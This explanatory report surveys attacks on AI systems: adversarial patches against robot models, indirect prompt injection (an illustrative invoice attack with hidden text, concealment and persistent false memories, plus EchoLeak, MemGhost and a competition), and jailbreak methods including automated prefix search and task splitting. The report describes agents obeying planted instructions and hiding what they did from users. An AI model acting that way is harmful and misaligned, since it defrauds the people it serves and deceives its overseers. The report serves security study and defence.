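Some robot arms now run on a model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs movements. Attackers can disturb these models with a printed patch, which changes a small area of the scene by as much as the printer allows. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has partial access to the model but can watch only the start of a task. The patch shifts the model's attention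 away from the object named in the instruction and pushes the arm into a sharply curved path.

In one test on a real robot arm, with 50 trials per condition, an 18 cm patch reduced task success to around 10%. But any strange object in view might confuse a robot, so a fair test also needs an unoptimised patch for comparison. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) both include one, in simulation.

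| Test | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues, real arm, bottle task | 72% | Not reported | 12% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, real arm, toy tiger task | 58% | Not reported | 8% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, simulation | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues, model used to design the patch | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% |
| Liu and colleagues, a different model | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% |

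*Share of tasks that the robot completed.*

On the model that Liu and colleagues used to design their patch, an unoptimised patch alone caused more than half of the performance loss. The effect of optimising was clearer on the second model, where the unoptimised patch lowered performance by about 7 points and the optimised one by 57, although the researchers had used nothing from that model in the design. They could also choose which object the robot would mishandle by placing the same patch under it. The patch is 25 cm across, though, so it is fairly conspicuous.

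*Hidden in Plain Sight* describes a test on a real robot arm. When the researchers inserted their patch into the camera's view, the arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

According to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), patches work less well on physical robots than in simulation because of cluttered scenes, motion blur and distorted perspective. But an attacker may not need a perfect view. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object visible to only one of the robot's cameras still cut task success by 14.3–18.6%. Wang, Han and colleagues found that simple filtering did little to stop their attack in simulation. Compressing the camera images lowered the attack's success rate from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring them lowered it to 80.2%.

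### What a defence can guarantee

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. Formally, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max *J*(θ, *x* + *d*, *y*), taken over every *d* within the bound ε.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with an attack such as projected gradient descent. A stronger attack may find a worse *d*, so adversarial training provides evidence of robustness but doesn't guarantee it. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

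Certified defences do give a guarantee, which the linear classifier can illustrate. The absolute values of its 1,000 weights add up to 100, so changing each feature by at most ε can move the score by at most 100ε. If ε is below 0.006, no attack can change the sign of a score of +0.6. The certificate doesn't cover the forger, who could change each feature by up to 0.01.

Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable way to guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter a large network's answer. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins a share *p* of the copies, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can overturn it. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and a change's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9,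 the guaranteed radius is 0.32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by one brightness level out of 255 gives a change of length 1.5. That is outside the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover such an attack, although the attack may still fail.

Other researchers use formal verification to prove that no change within the bound can alter a network's answer. This takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale to large networks.

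All these guarantees cover only changes within the bound the defender has chosen. A patch changes a few pixels by a great deal, so it exceeds a limit on the change per pixel. A poster that replaces the whole sign can also fall outside the bound. Even within the bound, a certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so if the model misread the original invoice, it will misread the altered one in the same way.

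Defences can help against changes that no formal bound covers, but tests then show only how well they resist the attacks tried. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars over about 19% of a speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same networks with the new defence did so in 12 of 16. The researchers did not adapt the patches to the defended networks, so an attacker who did would probably do better.

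### Do real attackers work this way?

A common criticism of this research is that hardly any real attacker has to keep changes small. Researchers set that limit themselves, and a fraudster will use whatever works. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

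Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation. This is direct evidence of what criminals do, but a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the study could have missed the most skilful attackers.

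A visible change can also be a more effective attack than a hidden one. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs with readable text to steer vehicles controlled by a language model. The attack succeeded in more than 87% of trials on a real robotic vehicle. One sign failed until the researchers changed its colours but kept its wording, so appearance still mattered. This kind of attack is closer to prompt injection than to a hidden change of pixels.

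Researchers who defend small bounds reply that worst cases expose weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. Small bounds also make errors easy to identify, because the correct answer stays the same when an image has barely changed, so a new answer must be a mistake. With a heavily cropped or blurred image, people may reasonably disagree about what it shows. Bounded attacks are therefore a good way to find faults in a model but a poor way to predict what criminals will try. A model that withstands every change within a bound of 8/255 may still fail when somebody crops the picture.

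Limiting the attacker to small changes is realistic in some cases. Someone uploading a banned image controls its exact pixels and wants viewers to see the content while the filter misses it. The supplier with the doctored invoice also needs the change to go unnoticed, because the bookkeeper may look at the scan. Criminals may not bother with such methods while cropping and wigs still work, but the results on commercial models suggest that they could use them if the simpler tricks stopped working.

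## How can text written by an outsider take over an AI agent?

Altering pixels requires a similar model to practise on and a lot of computation. An outsider can also write instructions in plain English and leave them where the kitchen firm's assistant will read them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because a language model can't reliably distinguish material it should process from instructions it should follow.

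### One stream of text

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The software around the model inserts markers to show the source of each stretch of text: the system prompt, the user, a tool such as a mailbox, or the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and to treat text from tools as information rather than instructions.

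But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that labelling some text as data imposes a distinction on a technology that does not make one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels and separators as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

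Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models distinguish between sources of text. They put identical passages of web text inside five kinds of marker and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the markers affected the model.

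The researchers then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With all the markers removed, it gave 83%, and with the whole conversation marked as user messages, it gave 85%. So text that sounded like reasoning produced much the same internal signal even when its markers were missing or wrong. Users' requests showed the same pattern. On four models, text written like a user's message but marked as tool output scored 76–88% as user text.

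This confusion can lead an agent to take harmful actions. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, using 212 different introductions to the same command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest. Some introductions raised the score just by claiming that the user had written the command. An introduction might also affect the agent for other reasons, but higher scores went with more uploads even among introductions that made the same claim. The models had 20 to 120 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

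Training still has some effect. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a plain planted command worked in only 0–2% of attempts on all but one of the models. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an article for the website Lawfare, therefore goes too far in claiming that a model processes a planted instruction with the same authority as a system command. But when Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, written to resemble the model's own thoughts, the success rate rose to 56–70%. They conclude that models have mostly memorised what familiar attacks look like and have not learned to track who is speaking. If so, a model could do very well on a published test and badly against somebody who keeps rewriting the attack.

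### The confused deputy

The stranger who emails the kitchen firm cannot log in to its bank, but the assistant can make payments, so he only has to influence the assistant. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority for him. No one has to steal a password or break in, since the bank receives a valid payment order from a system the firm authorised.

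NCSC prefers this description to the more common comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, because a database treats them differently. A language model does not distinguish between them, so NCSC calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record, the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models either.

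The comparison with SQL injection also understates the possible damage. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, the paper on which the Lawfare article draws, that SQL injection mostly harms one database, whereas an attacker who plants text can use whatever permissions the AI application has. If the kitchen firm's assistant could only summarise emails, the worst result would be a false summary. Since it can also write notes and make payments, the stranger can try to make it do both.

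### One email, step by step

The attack on the kitchen firm might go as follows.

**Planting.** The stranger sends an ordinary-looking invoice. Below the total is a passage meant for the assistant, written in white on a white background. Some attackers instead use characters that a model can read but most programs do not display.

The assistant processes the mailbox every morning, so nobody at the firm has to open the email. Software first extracts the text and discards the formatting, so the white letters reach the model in the same form as the black ones.

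**Adoption** happens when the model treats the passage as part of its job. The passage does not need to sound hostile, and might simply state that the supplier has changed banks and that the bookkeeper has already approved the new account. Some attackers write the instruction to take effect only after a later event, such as the user saying thank you. Brodt and colleagues describe this delay as a way around agents that fix their plan before reading anything from outside.

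The assistant uses its tools to change the account number in its notes and pay the invoice. Both actions are part of its normal work, so neither looks out of place.

**Concealment.** The assistant tells the bookkeeper that it has paid the invoice but leaves out the change of account, following instructions in the planted passage. The record of its tool calls includes the change, but someone would have to read the record to notice.

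The attack persists because the false account number stays in the assistant's notes. When the real supplier sends an invoice next month, the assistant pays the stranger again, even if he sends no more emails.

The attack can fail if the model ignores the passage, or if the firm's payment tool blocks new accounts until the bookkeeper approves them on a separate screen. But if the approval rule exists only in the system prompt, the model may follow the stranger's text instead.

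### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which defenders can use to look for places to stop it. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues published one for "promptware", their term for text, images or sound that make an AI application behave as if it had malware. The Lawfare article introduced the chain to a wider audience in February. The email to the kitchen firm uses about four of its seven stages.

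| Stage | What happens | At the kitchen firm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's input | The assistant reads the invoice |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training or its operator's rules | The assistant disregards the rule on new accounts |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what tools and data it has | Not used |
| Persistence | The planted text survives beyond one session | The false account number stays in the notes |
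| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | Not used |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, agents or programs | Not used |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he came for | The assistant pays the stranger |

Brodt and colleagues don't give evasion its own stage because they treat it as part of every stage. They equate privilege escalation with jailbreaking, and say an attacker can skip it when he wants something the model would do anyway. Paying invoices is ordinary work, so the stranger may need very little jailbreaking. They also say that stages can overlap or come in a different order, and offer the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a strict classification.

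Other demonstrations show the stages missing from the kitchen firm's case. In "Invitation Is All You Need" (2025), researchers planted text in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of him. In the "Morris II" demonstration (2024), an email containing planted text made an email assistant copy that text into the messages it drafted, so the text spread to the recipients. Another researcher stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch new commands from a web page, which gave him continuing control.

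Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The cases from 2023 covered only two or three stages of an attack, while many of the later ones covered four or five. At least 21 cases covered four or more stages according to the abstract, and at least 15 according to the introduction. The paper's table of cases supports the higher figure. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, so the trend is better evidence of what has become possible than of what criminals do. Part of the trend probably comes from changes in the products, since an attacker can use fewer stages against an assistant without memory or other tools.

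### A public competition

A demonstration shows that an attack can work but not how often. To measure how often planted text succeeds, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Of their roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%.

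The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had an ordinary task, a harmful action and a place where an attacker could plausibly write, such as a code comment or an advertisement. In one, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The participant controls the text of a marketing email and must get the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

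The example shows why the competition also required concealment. Users mostly see an agent's final reply, and if it looks normal they will probably accept the result. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored whether the reply gave it away. Both checks applied in 32 scenarios. Seven others used only the program, so concealment did not count there, and two used only the AI judge.

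Requiring the attack to stay hidden made success considerably rarer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the AI judge. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter did. A firm that cares about every false payment, hidden or not, should therefore expect rates roughly two to four times the published ones for these models.

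The published success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt worked in 35% of the 37 scenarios used for the final results against Claude Opus 4.5, and in all of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between the models' success rates and their scores on a test of scientific knowledge was weak and not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

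### Attacks that transfer

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in the competition and on two others. Attacks that had worked on a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL model worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses would therefore do best to practise on the strongest one available.

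Some texts also worked across tasks. The researchers grouped the successful attacks by similarity and found 63 that differed by only a few words. Together, these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They all told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel, so that the agent treated the planted text as privileged instructions. A single participant wrote all 63, which means one person's template can be reused against many kinds of agent with little work.

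### An upper bound on what?

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. "Single-turn" means that the attacker plants one piece of text and cannot continue the attack after seeing the agent's response. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find out or guess what the kitchen firm's assistant was doing. The organisers also switched off outside filters and ran most models without extended reasoning, which may make models more resistant.

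The bound applies to the attacker's knowledge, not to the danger any one firm faces. The success rates average over all the participants' attempts, including early drafts and the work of beginners. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest count as failures. When the organisers reran attacks that had already beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again on the same model. An attacker who has a working text therefore has a much better chance of success than 0.5%.

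Repeated attempts also help the attacker. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. An attacker has many chances to try against a firm that receives hundreds of emails a day.

### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found a serious flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker only had to send an email that Copilot would later read while answering an employee's question. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the email got past four obstacles in turn.

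| Obstacle | Why it failed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for planted instructions | The text read like a request to the human recipient | Copilot took in the instructions |
| Removal of outside links from answers | The filter missed one way of writing a link | The answer contained the attacker's address with confidential data attached |
| The user has to click | The address was for an image, which loads automatically | The data could leave without a click |
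| List of approved sites for images | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses | The data reached the attacker's server |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. A victim would have seen a normal answer and perhaps a broken image. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it.

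The cases collected by Brodt and colleagues include demonstrations of data theft through prompt injection from Bing Chat in 2023 and Slack's AI in 2024. Both came before EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. EchoLeak stands out more for not requiring the victim to click on anything.

A flaw in the email program Superhuman had a similar cause, an approved address that could pass data to someone the company had not approved. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes how one planted email, read while the assistant was summarising recent mail, made it send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts forms, so a request for an "image" there could submit data to a form. The company fixed the flaw.

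Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", says this sort of theft is possible when an agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send information out. The kitchen firm's assistant meets all three conditions.

### A warning that came too late

Manus is an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account and run code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email with hidden instructions. Manus warned the user that the email was malicious, but the researchers found that it had started to follow the instructions before a security check interrupted it.

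They then hid a harmless program in an email by writing it in an obscure form of JavaScript. Manus tried to decode the text to read it, and the method it chose ran the program. The warning appeared only afterwards. Manus treated the email's content as data rather than as an order, but handled it unsafely, so even a model that always correctly identified who was speaking could make the same mistake. Salt Labs reported the flaw, and the attack no longer works.

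An earlier problem with Manus was a more typical confused deputy case. According to Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, planted text could make the agent use one of its own tools to open part of its machine to the internet without asking a person to confirm.

### Four demonstrations in July 2026

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that all four exploited the same underlying flaw, but they entered by different routes. Two came through suppliers, one using a poisoned model that anyone could download and one using connectors to outside services whose behaviour changed. The other two used a forged click and a planted email.

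The forged click worked against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. It has nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's email, which start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the assistant did not check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could fake one. Constantin writes that any extension could do this, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension must be able to run code on Claude's website. The user still has to approve the task in the default mode, but not in the "Act without asking" mode.

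In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' complaint that this limited the requests an extension could make but not who could make them. The assistant was a confused deputy, but the attack did not need planted text to persuade the model. A conventional check on the click would address the cause here, but not in the email attack.

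### Memories that an outsider wrote

The fourth demonstration attacked long-term memory. In September 2024, researchers had already shown that a web page could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Brodt and colleagues distinguish planted text that returns only if a search finds it, such as text in an old email or document, from text in notes that the agent loads at the start of every session, which returns whatever the user asks about.

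*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) introduced MemGhost, a program that writes emails to plant false memories in personal AI assistants. The researchers trained it against a copy of one, rewarding emails that made the assistant save a note without mentioning it in its reply. In an actual attack, MemGhost writes one email and gets no feedback from the victim. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), one false memory it planted was that the user's daily limit on a payment service had risen to $10,000.

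The researchers tested MemGhost on 56 new cases and counted a success only if the assistant saved the note, said nothing about it and let it affect a later conversation. When the assistant worked in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack generally succeeded less often when the user could see the reply. Background work helps the attacker because the assistant often sends no message for the user to notice.

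These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.5–8.5% in the competition. MemGhost's figures are for finished emails that a trained program had optimised, while the competition counted every draft by every participant, and the models and tasks were also different. The MemGhost tests started with the email already in an inbox that the assistant reads, so they left out spam filters, which would stop some real attacks.

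An attacker can also plant false information in an agent's memory through a web page. To demonstrate this, the security company Forcepoint built a travel assistant and a page that looked like official booking advice but contained hidden text for AI readers. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the assistant saved the hidden text as a trusted fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel company. The demonstration shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds.

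The delay makes such attacks hard to notice. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, written by one of the researchers, describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others had no effect until a particular event. Checks that looked at one step at a time could miss both kinds until the damage appeared in a later interaction. At the kitchen firm, the false account number might sit in the notes for weeks before the supplier's next invoice arrives. The bookkeeper would then see a genuine invoice, and the email that caused the wrong payment could be hundreds of messages back.

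## How do users get a model to break its developer's rules?

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user, such as an employee of the kitchen firm, who can read every reply. A model that always identified the source of an instruction correctly would resist instructions planted by third parties, but a jailbreak could still work because the instructions do come from the user, who is entitled to make requests.

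After a refusal, the user can reword his request or start a new conversation, in which the model usually has no record of the earlier attempts. But the developer can read what he types, link it to an account and ban him. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of triggering a ban. A patient user would almost certainly succeed eventually if there were no bans, but his chance of succeeding before he loses the account is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. Ten accounts would raise it to about 61%, so bans work best where new accounts are hard to get.

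Banning users doesn't work when anyone can download a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading developers' safeguards, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of that work. AISI found that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals from such models and turn off any monitoring, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer hosts.

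### Two proposed causes

Suppose a developer trains its model never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons why a user might still get the model to do so.

One is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and a user can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. He might say that he is a teacher preparing a lesson on the ending, and ask the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes. Training penalises refusals of harmless instructions, and an instruction about how to begin looks harmless. Once the reply has begun that way, a refusal is unlikely, because few of the texts the model learned from agree warmly and then decline.

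Wei and colleagues call the other cause mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous range of text, including rare languages and simple ciphers, but its safety training uses far fewer examples. The model might therefore keep the murderer's name secret in English but reveal it in a cipher it understands.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the second explanation. It found that attack techniques a model could resist individually could get through when combined, as one would expect if safety training had covered only familiar patterns. Still, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. The theory is hard to refute because almost any successful jailbreak can be explained by one cause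 or the other after the fact.

### Letting a program do the searching

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An attacker who can read these probabilities can choose an opening that a compliant answer would have, such as "The murderer was", and score any prompt by how likely it makes that opening. If *x* is the prompt and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens of the opening, the score is

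log P(*t*₁ | *x*) + log P(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

A program changes a few words of the prompt and recomputes the score, which is the chance that the model's answer begins with the opening the attacker wants. It keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this thousands of times. If the chance rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20, a few dozen tries will probably produce the opening. The model might still change course after that or name the wrong character, so a person or another model has to read the answer.

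Users of commercial models often cannot see these probabilities, but they can have a second model grade each reply and rewrite the prompt. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) compared four families of automated attack on two Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises, which hide a request in the same way every time, hardly ever worked, while searches that adapted to the replies accounted for most of the successes. Developers may therefore have fixed much of the weakness to familiar disguises that Wei and colleagues described, but not the weakness to new ones. Three AI models checked each apparent success by majority vote, so the results depend on how accurately those models judged.

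AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) introduced an automated attack that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### A forbidden question in innocent pieces

A user can sometimes get information that a model has been told to withhold by asking for it in pieces. Suppose a developer tells a model not to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A user could ask who inherits the house, which characters return in the sequel and why the detective visits the greenhouse. Each is an ordinary question about a book, but together the answers identify the murderer. The user can combine them outside the system, where no filter can check the result.

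A filter that judges each message separately has almost no chance of catching a harmful task split into innocent-looking requests. A filter that reads the whole conversation does better, and some models now do this themselves. In tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. But a user can also spread the pieces over several conversations, accounts or companies' models. If the developer blocked every suspicious fragment, it would also turn away everyone with an innocent reason to ask. The method's main limit is that the user must know how to divide the task and reassemble the results, so it probably helps experts more than beginners.

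### How many hours does a jailbreak take?

Researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, because a single harmful answer is often of little use to someone with a long project. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information out of a model.

By the time of its December 2025 report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Two of these tests covered safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

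The improvement was uneven. AISI often found the same system much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, and basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, which Dziemian and colleagues also found for planted instructions. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

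### Classifiers around the model

Much of that effort has gone into classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. A user who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past the classifiers.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of its classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. The next version increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38% and the use of computing power by 23.7%. Anthropic then offered rewards to anyone who could break it, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

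*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that uses less compute. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier, which judges a reply together with the conversation around it. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model, though this doesn't rule out attacks that got detailed answers to a few of them.

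Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, uses the same two-stage approach for hacking requests. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity rather than its words. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and the user is told which model answered. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without these restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. The *System Card* reports several tests of the hacking safeguards:

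| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions on finding and exploiting software flaws |
| AISI | Fable 5 | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a malicious agent task, never reliably a whole long one |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simpler task |
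| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working exploit for one Firefox flaw |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The automated attacker could split a task into pieces and rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with those models' ordinary safeguards, so the new classifiers made a large difference against it.

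The bounty figures are weaker evidence than the hours spent would imply, because participants could not rewind conversations and lacked the access needed to automate their attacks. AISI's testers needed only hours to get useful answers, which suggests that skill and access matter more than the number of attempts. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time its testers spent does not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

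Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Another of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreaks, and none worked. Both results may be right, because that tester tried only single hacking requests and may have used different jailbreaks from 0DIN's.

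### The dispute over Fable 5

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions and published screenshots on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It added that talking a model past its refusals does not disable the separate classifiers.

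On 12 June the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

The government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The best outside account of the Amazon research comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had privately shown the paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems. It refused, but when they asked it to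 fix the code, it did. They then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris argues that this is not a bypass, because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the output included code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. In the company's own tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

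The Amazon finding was probably a jailbreak in the plain sense, since Fable 5 declined a task and then did much of the same work when the request was reworded. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through, and calls this a safety margin. It classes the finding as a minor jailbreak, one that got into the margin but did not reach the harmful behaviour the margin guards against. A narrow harmful jailbreak would unlock one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them.

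Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, much as Moussouris had warned when she wrote that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defence. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### Does it matter if the information is public?

Anthropic's answer to Pliny the Liberator relies on the common argument that a model gives away very little by revealing the murderer's name, because anyone can learn it by buying the novel.

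Anthropic built this reasoning into a draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks, which it published after restoring Fable 5. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily he can turn it into an attack and how easily he can learn of it. If the first score is zero, the other three do not count. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

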